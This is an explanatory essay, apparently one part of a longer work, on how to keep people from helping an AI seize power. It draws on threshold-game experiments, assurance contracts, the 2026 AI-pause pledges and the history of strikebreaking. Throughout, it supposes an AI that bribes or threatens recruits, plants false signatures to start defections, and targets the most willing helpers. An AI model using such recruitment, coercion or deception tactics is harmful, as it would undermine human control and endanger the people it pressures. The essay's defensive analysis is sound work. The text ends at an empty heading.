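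According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if its location is very uncertain, than when there is none. In the 2012 experiment, a purely selfish player facing an uncertain threshold would have bought no chips, but more than a third of the students bought exactly their ten cheap chips.

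The running example is closer to the uncertain version than it may look. If the AI needed some number of helpers and nobody knew the number, each defection would raise its chance of winning by a fixed amount, as in the example. Each defection therefore adds too little risk to keep a selfish person loyal without a punishment.

Loyalists also need to know how many of them are enough. If the AI's unaided chance of winning is 0.30, they need 597. If that chance might be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35, they need somewhere between 497 and 697. Aiming for 697 is less of a burden than aiming high was in Magdeburg, where every extra chip cost money, because a loyalist who expects most others to be loyal gives up nothing by joining them.

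Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that climate negotiators should not rely on the fear of a threshold that nobody can locate. They pointed instead to agreements that make joining worthwhile once others have joined, such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. The equivalent here would be penalties for defecting that don't depend on how many helpers the AI needs, such as losing access or a job if caught.

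### Taking the results out of the laboratory

All of these games were played for small sums. The students in Texas could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in about two hours, and those at Brown took home $34.35 on average. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every player an extra €20 so that nobody could lose money. When the choice is whether to side with an AI, a defector could lose their freedom and a loyalist their life. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same amount doesn't change how much doubt cooperation can survive. But an experiment that offers $35 cannot show how people would choose between loyalty and their children's safety.

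The players also knew what every combination of choices would pay, whereas nobody knows what an AI would do with its helpers. The Magdeburg result is mildly reassuring, since groups there coped well without knowing exactly how much they stood to lose. But even the smallest possible loss was €10, more than the €6 that a fair share cost. Uncertainty about life under an AI might be more harmful if some people came to think that such a life would be pleasant.

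A bigger difference is that nobody was working against the players. In Magdeburg, a spinning wheel set the threshold at random. An AI could move the threshold by finding ways to manage with fewer helpers, and it would benefit from keeping people confused about the number. Telling loyalists how many of them are needed would also tell the AI how many people it has to win over.

An AI could also choose whom to approach. Experiments measure how people behave on average, but a recruiter needs only the most willing, so an average that looks reassuring for a population of 1,000 can be useless for protecting one door. If 30 percent of people would accept an offer whatever others did, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of the five technicians would.

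Most of the players were students, who may be less experienced than the engineers and officials an AI would most want to recruit. Enough replications have found conditional cooperation that it is unlikely to be peculiar to one university. There is much less evidence on whether people with power over others behave the same way, or whether people still cooperate conditionally when their colleagues are frightened.

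In several of these games, players could also practise, and they got honest reports of what others had done. People deciding whether to help an AI might get only one chance, and defectors would hide. A loyalist who wanted to match others would have to rely on guesses, official statements or figures from the AI itself. Refusals are easier to make public, and people willing to put their names to them could give such loyalists real evidence that others are refusing.

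## Designing a pledge that binds only if enough people sign

Someone who publicly refuses an AI's offer takes a risk if hardly anyone else refuses. In the running example, a lone loyalist among 999 defectors can expect only 20.05, and the AI would know whom to threaten. A threshold pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, reduces this risk by binding its signers only if at least a stated number of people sign.

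### How an assurance contract works

Suppose ten neighbours want a street light that costs 1,000 and would be worth 150 to each of them. If everyone pays 100, each gains 50, but a neighbour who pays while others refuse may lose the 100. Under an assurance contract, each signs a promise to pay 100 that binds only if all ten sign. A signer then either gains 50 or pays nothing.

The philosopher David Schmidtz proposed contracts that bind only if enough people sign as a way to pay for public goods without taxation. In 1989 the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a version in which a collector returns everyone's money if the total falls short of the target. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work in much the same way.

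The contract removes the fear of wasting money, but it may not give people much reason to sign. A neighbour who expects somebody to refuse gets nothing either way, and so may not bother. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in 1998, the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays the signers a bonus if the contract fails. With a bonus of 5, each neighbour faces these payoffs:

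| The other nine neighbours | Sign | Don't sign |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | 50 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | 5 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so all ten sign. The organiser never pays the bonus, because the promise of it prevents the situation in which it would be due. The briber who pays only for the deciding vote uses the same device for the opposite purpose.

This reasoning holds only if every neighbour must sign for the pledge to bind. If nine payments of about 111 were enough, someone who expected the other nine to sign would do better to stay out and get the light for free.

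Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in laboratory crowdfunding campaigns (*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, 2021). The bonuses made campaigns succeed more often. Offering them only to early contributors worked about as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less. These experiments are good evidence that bonuses help to collect commitments, but they provide little evidence about whether people would keep a dangerous promise, because the organisers already held the contributors' money.

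### When a loyalty pledge enforces itself

With a punishment of 10, the running example is an assurance game, and 597 loyal people can protect the whole group without anyone enforcing their promises. A pledge with 596 signers only just holds. The other 404 people still have no reason to defect, because even the last of them to do so would lose 0.01. But if all 404 did defect, a signer who followed them would neither gain nor lose.

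The number of signers depends heavily on the punishment:

| Punishment | Signers needed for the pledge to enforce itself |
|---|---|
| 0 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 928 |
| 10 | 597 |
| 20 | 265 |
| 40 | 0 |

With no punishment, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma, so signatures alone can't protect the group. A punishment of 40 makes a pledge unnecessary. Between these extremes, a government can set a smaller punishment if the organisers of a pledge recruit enough signers. Doubling the punishment from 10 to 20 would cut the number of signers needed by more than half.

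### What signers promise

"I will stay loyal to humanity" would make a poor pledge, because people disagree about what it forbids. Some would think it ruled out arguing for AI rights or working for a company that uses AI agents. A better pledge would list specific acts. Signers could promise not to give an AI passwords or model weights without authorisation, not to rent servers for it under a false name, and to report any offer within a day. The duty to report is useful because a recruit who keeps quiet about the first offer breaks the pledge, possibly weeks before doing any damage.

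A conditional promise such as "I will refuse to help an AI seize power if 596 other people refuse" suggests that helping would be acceptable if fewer did. If the pledge failed, its signers might feel freer to defect than if nobody had proposed it. The organisers can avoid this by making the refusal unconditional and applying the threshold only to burdens that make sense only when shared, such as revealing one's name or submitting to audits.

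They also have to decide whose signatures count. In the example from the section on what one defection changes, ten key-holders account for 0.30 of the 0.50 that all the defections add to the AI's chance of winning. If those ten stay loyal, the AI's chance cannot rise above 0.50 even if the other 990 people defect, and at 0.50 defecting is still slightly worse than staying loyal. Ten reliable signatures would then achieve what otherwise takes 597. But if one of the ten had secretly joined the AI, its chance could reach 0.53, and an ordinary person who expected the other 989 to defect would gain by joining them.

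### Setting the threshold

A higher threshold gives signers more protection if the pledge takes effect, but makes it less likely to take effect at all. In the running example, 597 is the lowest safe threshold only if every signature is honest and the AI's strength is known.

Some signers may already work for the AI. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, considers infiltrators who sign a statement and repudiate it as soon as the organisers publish it. If at most a known number of signers could do this, the organisers should add that number to the threshold. If they know only the largest share that could be false, they should divide by the share that must be true:

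| Share of signatures that may be false | Signatures needed to leave 597 honest ones |
|---|---|
| 0% | 597 |
| 10% | 664 |
| 20% | 747 |
| 30% | 853 |
| 40% | 995 |

If 300 people refuse to sign anything, a pledge can collect at most 700 signatures, and it works only if no more than about 15 percent of them are false. A group of signers whom everyone trusts would help, because only the other signatures would then need an allowance for false ones. With 100 trusted signers and up to 20 percent of the other signatures false, the pledge needs 722 signatures in total instead of 747.

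Besides weakening the pledge, an AI could use false signatures to try to start the kind of cascade the pledge was meant to prevent. It could have its recruits sign, wait until the organisers announced success, and then have them all publicly change sides on the same day. Loyalists who had relied on the announcement would not know how many other signatures were false, and fear might lead them to change sides too.

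The organisers also have to choose a threshold without knowing how strong the AI is. They could set it at 697, the number needed if the AI's unaided chance of winning is 0.35 instead of 0.30. Laboratory groups did badly when nobody knew the threshold, but the organisers can tell everyone how many signatures bring the pledge into force, even if nobody knows how many loyalists it takes to stop the AI. They therefore do better to announce one cautious number than a range.

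### Keeping names secret until enough people have signed

People may fear being among the first to sign. Cashman, an economist at MIT, analyses what he calls a Social Assurance Contract, in which an administrator collects signatures in private and publishes all the names together once there are enough. If too few people sign, nobody outside learns who did. In his example, a controversial letter becomes public only if 200 members of a university's faculty sign it, and otherwise the organisers destroy the list.

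Cashman compares this with an open letter, assuming, as in global games, that each person thinks every level of participation by the others is equally likely. One of his numerical examples works as follows:

1. A committed core of 20 percent of the group will sign whatever happens. The cost of being named is 1 minus the share of the group on the list, so it is 0.8 if only the core signs and 0 if everyone does.
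2. For an open letter, the average cost over all the possible levels of participation is 0.40. A person signs only if having their name on the letter is worth at least 0.40 to them.
3. With a secret list that becomes public at 70 percent, the organisers publish in 37.5 percent of the possible cases. The average cost of being named in those cases is 0.15.
4. Signing secretly also costs 0.06 in effort, which the signer pays whether or not the list becomes public. Recovering this in only 37.5 percent of cases takes a benefit of 0.16.
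5. The secret list therefore attracts anyone who values being on it at 0.31 or more.

People between 0.31 and 0.40 would sign the secret list but not the open letter. The same formula shows how sensitive the result is to the threshold:

| Names become public at | Chance of publication | Benefit a person needs in order to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 37.5% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 12.5% | 0.53 |

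With a 50 percent threshold, each signer would lose 0.50 if the list barely reached it, more than the people it was meant to attract would accept. With a 90 percent threshold, publication is so unlikely that signing is rarely worth the effort. Both of these secret lists do worse than the open letter.

Cashman's contract also needs the committed core. If the core could not reach the threshold by itself even in the best conditions, nobody else would have a firm reason to sign first, and his argument that people will sign would fail.

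Signers have to trust whoever keeps the list, because a dishonest administrator could pass their names to their opponents. Cashman models this risk. In the 70 percent example, his formula implies that the secret list beats the open letter only if people are more than 96 percent sure the administrator is honest. He describes a design in which several trustees have to act together to read the list, but nobody has yet built and audited it. A paper list kept in several safes might be better against an AI that can break into computer systems.

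Cashman assumes that a longer list is safer for each person on it, because an employer has limited time and money for punishing people. An AI that can run many copies of itself may have no such limit. A long list still gives signers some protection, because it makes the AI less likely to win. If the AI threatens to make each signer worse off by 10 after it wins, a signer expects to lose about 8 when everyone else defects, and 3 when nobody does.

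But the AI can also use a public list to choose whom to threaten. If it publishes that threat and exempts any signer who changes sides, the pledge needs 931 signers to enforce itself instead of 597. The AI could use the same list to decide whom to bribe, starting with the people who are not on it.

It may therefore be better never to publish the names on a loyalty pledge. Loyalists need to know how many others have promised, and a trusted body could check the signatures and certify the number. Cashman calls this a credible poll. This would not work for a protest letter, which is meant to show that particular people stand behind a statement. Keeping the names secret also prevents signers of a loyalty pledge from checking the list for colleagues they distrust.

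The organisers should also avoid publicising a failed pledge. If they announced that only 200 people had signed, waverers would learn that most of their colleagues had not. A public running total has the same drawback early on, although it can encourage people as it approaches the threshold. One compromise is to show the total only after it reaches a respectable level.

### Checking signatures and conduct

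The administrator has to check that each signer is a real person in the right group and has signed only once. This is harder when the signers want to hide from their employer. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal described below, concludes that there is probably no risk-free way to confirm a work email address.

Checking whether signers keep their promise is harder still, because people can defect in secret and nobody can prove that they have never accepted an offer. The administrator could occasionally send signers a fake offer from an AI and see who reports it. Signers would have to agree to this beforehand, and suspecting that any offer might be a test would give them another reason to report real ones.

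The organisers can also replace promises about private behaviour with arrangements that others can see. If the five technicians agree to fit a lock that opens only with all five keys, their colleagues can inspect the lock instead of relying on each technician's word.

### Enforcing the promise when nobody would punish a defector

Without punishment, the pledge needs its own penalty. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, studies agreements in which players give something up if they defect. In his example, two suspects face the prisoner's dilemma. If both confess, each serves five years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. Before the police question them, they agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. Confessing is now worse for each suspect whatever the other one does, so neither confesses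 and nobody serves the extra time.

Fligler's rule is to set the penalty just above the most that a player could gain by defecting. In the running example without punishment, that maximum is 7.95, the gain of the last defector. If the organisers catch only one defector in four, the penalty has to be above 31.8.

The type of penalty also matters. A deposit that a court returns only after a human victory would not deter a signer who is sure that the AI will win. An immediate penalty, such as losing a job or access to a system, would work better. An oath may restrain some people even when no institution is left to collect a penalty.

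Fligler proves that signing is always the better choice if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs. As with the street light, this is because no one can benefit from the agreement while staying outside it. But if a pledge among 1,000 people must be unanimous, a single person the AI has already recruited can block it.

A lower threshold removes each person's veto but allows free riding again. If 597 people signed an enforceable pledge and the other 403 defected without punishment, each signer could expect 49.85 and each defector 54.87. Both groups would do far better than the 28 each could expect if all 1,000 defected, but everybody would prefer to be among the 403. Organisers who expect no help from the law therefore have to choose between requiring everyone to sign, which lets one person block the pledge, and accepting fewer signatures, which gives people a reason to leave signing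 to others.

### Closing date and renewal

A pledge with a refund bonus needs a closing date, because otherwise it never fails and nobody collects the bonus. If the pledge fails, the organisers should pay the bonus on that date. If they waited until after the struggle with the AI, payment would depend on who won.

A closing date also gives people a reason to stop waiting. Without one, anyone unsure can put off the decision until more people have signed, and if everyone does this the total never grows. But an AI can plan around an announced date, for example by making its offers just beforehand.

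Signatures lapse as people change jobs, change their minds or accept an offer. If 5 percent of 700 signatures lapsed each year, about 600 would still be valid after three years and fewer than 597 after four. The organisers could ask signers to renew every year, although too few renewals would be as discouraging as a failed pledge. Signers also need a way to withdraw, or cautious people will not sign. Withdrawals during a crisis could lead others to withdraw, so the pledge could require several months' notice.

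### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

One pledge outside AI has used most of these devices for almost twenty years. The Electoral College chooses the US president, and nearly all states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, states promise to give their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. The promise takes effect only when the member states hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes.

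Once the compact's members hold 270 electoral votes, they can decide the election whatever the other states do, just as the 597 signers can decide the outcome in the running example. Before that, a member state gives up nothing and chooses its electors as before. The compact counts electoral votes rather than states, so California's signature adds far more than Vermont's.

States have been joining the compact since 2007. Lopez (2026), in *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners*, reported that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the bill adding Virginia in April 2026. As of November 2026, 18 states and the District of Columbia had joined, according to *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, a page by National Popular Vote, which campaigns for the compact. Together they hold 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the threshold.

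The remaining 48 electoral votes may be much harder to get than the last 48. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, carried all 19 member jurisdictions in 2024. The campaign's most promising targets include Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, closely contested states that candidates give a lot of attention under the present system. The people who find it easiest to sign a pledge usually sign first, so fast early growth is a poor guide to whether the pledge will reach its threshold.

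States can join the compact at any time, but it governs an election only if its members hold 270 electoral votes on 20 July of that year. If a state withdraws after that date, it remains bound until the next president is in office, so it cannot back out when later polls suggest that the rule will help a candidate it opposes.

The compact's weakness is enforcement. A state whose voters had preferred the loser would be under great pressure to break its promise, and only state law and the courts could hold it to the compact. Opponents would also challenge the compact in court. In *Bill Analysis*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Pingel and Burdett (2026) argue that it faces serious constitutional objections. Because the compact has never taken effect, nobody knows whether the members would keep their word.

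### Pledges about AI

In the past two years, campaigners have used or proposed several conditional promises aimed at slowing AI development. None binds people to refuse an AI's offers, but each ran into at least one of the design problems above.

*The march on Washington.* The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for an international ban on building superintelligent AI. On the book's website, people can promise to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same promise. The organisers explain in *March to Stop Superintelligence* that a large march can be powerful but a small one can send the wrong message. They have set no closing date and aim to give at least a month's notice of the march.

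At the end of May 2026 the site showed 1,056 pledges, about 1 percent of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked only for updates. Visitors can see how far away the target is, and signers must promise to travel on an unknown date that may be years away. A first target of 10,000, perhaps for a march in another city, would seem more achievable. But if the organisers are right about small marches, a march of that size might also do harm.

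*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in May 2026, proposes a pledge for researchers at the leading laboratories to stop work on making AI more capable for some months if enough employees at every such laboratory sign. Signers could take leave or work only on safety. The proposal is partly inspired by biologists who agreed to stop their own work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

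A secure website would keep the signers' names secret until the condition was met and would publish a running total for each laboratory under a disguised name. The number of signers required and the length of the stoppage would be decided after a survey of employees. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up.

The proposal names seven laboratories in the United States, Britain and China. The stoppage would happen only if enough people signed at every one, so the least willing laboratory could prevent it. If each laboratory had an 80 percent chance of getting enough signers, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would do so would be only 21 percent. The proposal raises the question of whether to leave out the Chinese laboratories, whose staff may face greater risks.

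SFist (2026) reported in March that the group Stop the AI Race had one demand, that the chief executive of each AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other laboratory did so. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that by July the others had to pause "credibly", and that Michael Trazzi, an organiser, added China to the condition. A crowd in the low hundreds marched through San Francisco that month.

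A laboratory gives up nothing until all the others have made the same promise, but a single refusal keeps the promise from taking effect. Organisers said that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that he was open to a conditional pause. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, went further in a statement that Sloan quotes, saying it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same and systems for checking this existed. This is a prediction, and the systems it depends on do not yet exist.

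If AI laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* suggests, each would be tempted to carry on in secret after the others had stopped, and a promise without verification would fail. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that a company that has promised to pause if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about what the others are doing, which companies seldom do. He therefore thinks such promises are not necessarily easier to obtain than a pause by one company alone, after which it could resume training if nobody followed.

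American competition law is another obstacle. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement between rival laboratories to slow down as an illegal restriction of output. Four of the companies have already been sued on these grounds, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. A contract with penalties is the obvious way to enforce the pledge, but it might also be the version most likely to be illegal.

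More has happened since then than the number of protesters would suggest, but not through a pledge. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 30 November, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He did not make the delay depend on what other companies did, and he argued that only a law could ensure that all of them complied.

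In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. The letter is not a conditional pledge, because the signers promised nothing themselves and it has no threshold.

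The open letter attracted far more signatures from laboratory staff than any pledge has. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. The count on the letter's site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,386. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes an estimate that the early signers included 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

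The gap between those shares and the 60 percent in the running example is less discouraging because a few people with access to model weights may matter more than thousands of their colleagues. Several chief scientists and heads of safety signed the letter, and anyone drafting a loyalty pledge for laboratory staff could approach them first, as the committed core that Cashman's contract needs. An AI could also use the list of signatories to identify them.

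## How strikes hold together and how they break

Trade unions have long faced a version of the defection problem. During a strike, an employer can approach strikers one at a time, and each one who goes back to work gets paid again but makes it harder for the others to win. Governments and historians have recorded thousands of strikes, so we know much more about strikebreaking than about how people would respond to an AI's offer.

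### The striker's sum

Suppose a worker who earns 150 a week expects a strike to last ten more weeks. Winning would be worth 3,000 to every employee, including those who had gone back early, because the new wage would apply to everyone. Staying out costs the worker 1,500 in lost wages. If there are 1,000 strikers and each adds 0.0005 to the chance of winning, staying out raises the worker's expected gain by only 1.50. A bonus for returning to work would widen the gap.

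Strikers often stick together even though, unlike a loyalist in the running example, they lose wages every week. *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) covers 4,528 American strikes from 1881 to 1886. In half of them, at least 98 percent of the workforce took part.

One reason is that unions penalise members who keep working. *Union strikes as coordination games* (Calvete and Griebeler, 2025) assumes that striking costs each worker g and that a victorious union imposes a penalty k on those who did not strike. Everyone gets the wage rise if the union wins, so it doesn't affect the decision, and a worker strikes if the chance of winning multiplied by k is more than g. As in other global games, workers have slightly different impressions, here of how long the employer can hold out. The strike's chance of success is then 1 − g/k. If g is 10, that chance is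 50 percent when k is 20, 75 percent when k is 40 and 87.5 percent when k is 80.

Calvete and Griebeler conclude that a union does better to support strikers and keep them informed than to go on raising the penalty. The formula gives a reason to support strikers, since halving the cost of striking helps as much as doubling the penalty, but no reason to keep them informed, because it leaves out workers' uncertainty.

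They also assume that a union punishes members who went back to work only if it wins the strike, because after a defeat too many will have gone back.

### Shame that fades as others go back

Colleagues can shun a strikebreaker before the outcome of the strike is known. *Strikes, Free Riders, and Social Customs* (Naylor, 1989) uses this shunning to explain how support for a strike can settle at a stable level even though each worker would be better off financially by going back to work. Naylor's more general *A Social Custom Model of Collective Action* (1989) assumes that people who join in gain a good reputation, which is worth more when more people join. The mathematics is the same if we instead think of people who stay out as feeling shame, which fades as more people stay out.

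Each worker has a sensitivity to reputation, ε, and loses d by striking. If a share μ of the workforce is on strike, a worker strikes when ε × μ is more than d. Suppose sensitivities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and d is 16. When 80 percent are on strike, striking is worthwhile for anyone with a sensitivity above 20, which is 80 percent of workers, so the number holds steady. Participation can also balance at 20 percent, but that balance is unstable. If slightly fewer people strike, the rest give up too, and if slightly more do, participation climbs to 80 percent.

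| Cost of striking | Share on strike when support is stable | Share below which the strike collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 20% |
| 21 | 70% | 30% |
| 24 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 26 | 0% | No strike can last |

As the cost rises from 16 to 24, a quarter of the strikers return to work. A further rise of 2 ends the strike. Organisers who see strikers returning slowly therefore can't assume the pace will stay slow.

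The result depends on people differing in sensitivity. If they didn't, the only stable outcomes would be that everyone strikes or nobody does. Naylor also considers people who feel guilty about breaking the custom whatever others do. A core of such people can raise participation in a strike past the critical share. Unions therefore have a reason to cultivate this guilt, and Naylor suggests they might do it while members are still joining for private benefits, such as those from a friendly society.

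Shame could partly replace punishment in the running example. Suppose humans never punish defectors, but people's sensitivities to shame are spread evenly from 0 to 25. About 805 of the 1,000 then stay loyal, provided that at least 395 are loyal at the start. If sensitivities only go up to 20, no one stays loyal.

VoxDev's *Scabs* (2019), titled after an insult for strikebreakers, describes a field experiment that tested how much such shame depends on being seen. Employers made job offers to villagers either in the street or inside the villagers' homes, where neighbours could not hear. Workers accepted less than the going wage in private but not in public. At the going wage, about 26 percent took the job, with no detectable difference between public and private offers.

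### The British miners' strike of 1984–85

The division that weakened this strike began with pay. In 1977, members of the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) voted against tying pay to output. The union's executive then let its areas negotiate their own bonus schemes, and the courts refused to stop this. Areas with thick, easily worked seams, such as Nottinghamshire, tended to do better from these schemes than areas like South Wales. The schemes therefore gave miners different interests, although they were not strictly a selective offer, because every area could have one. They also set a precedent for areas to act independently after a national vote.

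In March 1984, the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's state-owned pits, moved to close Cortonwood colliery in Yorkshire and announced further closures. Miners in Yorkshire and Scotland stopped work, and the strike spread. The union's president, Arthur Scargill, and its executive supported these area strikes without holding a national ballot. Three ballots in 1982 and 1983 had failed to produce the majority needed for a national strike. Opponents of a ballot also argued that miners in safe pits should not be able to vote away the jobs of miners in threatened ones.

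Nottinghamshire's miners voted against striking in their own ballot in mid-March, and most of the roughly 32,000 kept working. Across the country, more than a fifth of miners worked from the start. The government had spent years stockpiling coal for a strike, and Nottinghamshire kept adding to the supply. In September, the High Court ruled the strike unlawful in England and Wales because there had been no national ballot, although a Scottish court found that the Scottish area had followed its rules.

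The Board then concentrated on getting men back into the striking pits. *The Great Strike*, a history by Callinicos and Simons that is sympathetic to the strikers, describes police going into mining villages to escort the first men to work. Pickets, who stood outside workplaces to persuade or pressure people not to go in, had to stay and guard their own pits, so a handful of returning men could keep many strikers busy.

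At the beginning of November, after the tenth round of talks had failed, the Board offered a Christmas bonus to anyone who returned. NZPA's *Coal Board extends bonus lure deadline* put the payout at £1,400, including holiday money. Most people assumed that miners had to be back by 19 November to get all of it, though the Board's director in north Derbyshire gave his men longer. The Board also offered miners a "group return", which a spokesman explained in a radio interview on 6 November (LBC/IRN, *Miners strike*, 1984). On Naylor's account, going back in a group would have been easier, since nobody had to be the first to go in alone.

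The Board published the number of men who came back. The figures below, all from its own counts, come from The Press' *More miners go back* (1984), from Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, and from Callinicos and Simons:

| Period | Strikers returning for the first time |
|---|---|
| First three days of the week of 5 November 1984 | more than 1,600 |
| Week of 12 November | 5,032 |
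| Week of 19 November | 5,959 |
| Week of 26 November | 2,159 |
| First full working fortnight of 1985 | 5,170 |

Returns to work fell by almost two thirds after the week of the supposed deadline, which suggests that the bonus affected when men went back. It is harder to say how many it persuaded, because other events may also have led men to return. Winter was coming, talks had just failed, and the Board had settled with the colliery supervisors' union, so a supervisors' strike was no longer likely to close the working pits. Returns may also have fallen because the strikers most willing to go back had probably done so by the end of November.

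About 124,000 miners were still on strike in the second week of November. Roughly one in ten of them returned to work in the three weeks from 12 November. The rest turned down the offer of £1,400, even though they had gone eight months without wages.

Managers cited the number of men returning to work to persuade others to go back. The People's History Museum holds a letter of 27 November telling a striker named Lenny Jones that 2,100 men in his region and 14,500 nationally had returned. Even an accurate count helped the Board, because each return made the next a little less shameful. The Board also had a motive to inflate the count, and the union disputed its figures.

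According to Callinicos and Simons, the surge back to work that the Coal Board hoped for after Christmas did not come, but the strike began to crumble in mid-January. On 3 March 1985, union delegates voted by 98 to 91 to return without an agreement. Many miners marched back behind their union banners. *Coal board says 85% of miners are back on first day* (Routledge, 1985) reports a figure that includes those who had been working all along.

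Later that year, miners in Nottinghamshire and some other areas formed a breakaway organisation, the Union of Democratic Mineworkers. They had kept earning wages by working through the strike, but this did not save their pits. Bevercotes colliery in Nottinghamshire, where the men had voted about two to one against striking, closed in 1993. By the end of 2015, every pit that was working in Britain in 1983 had closed.

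### The American air traffic controllers, 1981

On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), wanted higher pay, safer conditions and a 32-hour week. Federal law forbade government employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan, whom the union had endorsed in the previous year's election, gave them 48 hours to return or lose their jobs.

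About 1,300 went back to work. On 5 August, Reagan dismissed the 11,345 who hadn't. The government barred them from returning to their old jobs, a ban that lasted until 1993. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept a reduced service running while the government trained replacements. The union lost its right to represent controllers before the end of the year.

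Roughly nine in ten strikers held out against a public deadline, a legal threat and the loss of a career. Each may have reasoned that the government could not run the airports without them and would have to take everybody back. If so, staying together was the sensible choice, as it is in an assurance game when enough people are loyal. They underestimated how well the government could manage without them, and more solidarity would not have corrected that mistake.

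Reagan's deadline is also a discouraging precedent for a government that hopes to win defectors back from an AI with a time-limited pardon. His offer had the same form and went to strikers who could still keep their jobs, yet few accepted. A group can ignore generous terms if its members expect to win and trust one another.

### What unions do to prevent strikebreaking

*Ballots.* Members learn from a vote how many others support a strike before anyone loses pay, and they can less easily say afterward that the leaders acted alone. In July 1981, about 95 percent of the voting controllers rejected the government's last offer, and most of them then stayed out. The NUM held no national vote, and a large minority never joined. Two strikes are too few to show how much the ballots mattered, because the controllers would probably have been more united than the miners anyway. Nottinghamshire's miners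 might also have refused to accept a narrow national majority for a strike, since areas had been able to ignore the result of the 1977 vote.

*Strike pay.* Money for strikers lowers d in Naylor's model. Isaac and colleagues found that American strikes in the 1880s were more likely to succeed when strikers had financial help, after allowing for other differences. The NUM could not afford regular strike pay, and in October 1984 a court seized its assets. The government also reduced benefits for strikers' families as if the union were providing strike pay. Local groups collected money and ran kitchens, which kept many families going but could not replace a wage.

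Picketing makes strikebreaking visible and so brings in the shame that Naylor describes. Its effect depends partly on the police. Employers in New York and Chicago used replacement workers in about 40 percent of strikes in the 1880s. In New York, where police escorted replacements through the picket lines, using them lowered a strike's chance of success by about 35 percentage points. In Chicago, where the mayor chose police commanders sympathetic to labour, it lowered the chance by about 21 points. The difference fits the idea that pickets work better when the police do not protect strikebreakers, though the comparison covers only two cities.

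Pressure on strikebreakers can turn into violence. In November 1984, two striking miners in South Wales dropped a concrete block from a bridge onto a taxi taking a man to work, killing the driver, David Wilkie. Organisers of resistance to an AI would face the same risk if they encouraged people to confront suspected collaborators.

*Exclusion.* In some pit villages, strikers never forgave the men who had gone back. Neighbours imposed this punishment after the strike had failed, which doesn't fit Calvete and Griebeler's assumption. Unlike a court's sentence, it does not depend on who wins. But a severe penalty with no chance of pardon, such as a lasting grudge, gives a strikebreaker no reason to rejoin the strike. The evidence that exclusion deters people is mostly testimony from close communities. Naylor predicts stronger solidarity among coal miners, who live and work together, than among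 farmworkers, who mix more with other people. Engineers at an AI company who can find new jobs and friends in another city may be more like the farmworkers.

Some unions made membership compulsory through closed-shop agreements, under which an employer would hire only union members. *The Free Rider Problem and a Social Custom Model* cites an estimate that these agreements covered about a quarter of British employees. Mining was effectively a closed shop, but that did not stop Nottinghamshire miners from working during the strike. Early unions also relied on oaths.

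Isaac and colleagues' results suggest that, of these problems, replacement workers matter most. They lowered a strike's chance of success by about 33 percentage points, wherever they came from. Having less than 98 percent of the workforce on strike lowered it by about 8 points, and having less than half lowered it by about 11. Union backing raised it by about 14. Employers may have hired replacements mainly for strikes they already expected to beat, so some of the 33-point drop may not be due to the replacements. The researchers did allow for pay, as a rough measure of skill, and for how long each strike lasted.

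On these figures, outsiders did more damage than colleagues who stayed at work. A pledge among an AI's 1,000 most useful contacts would have the same weakness if the AI could recruit from everyone else. Extending the pledge to people who might be asked to replace them could help. In 1881, a foundry in Newark brought in 50 replacements from New York. When the replacements learned they were there to break a strike, they refused to work and demanded a day's pay for the journey.

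### The strikebreaker's case

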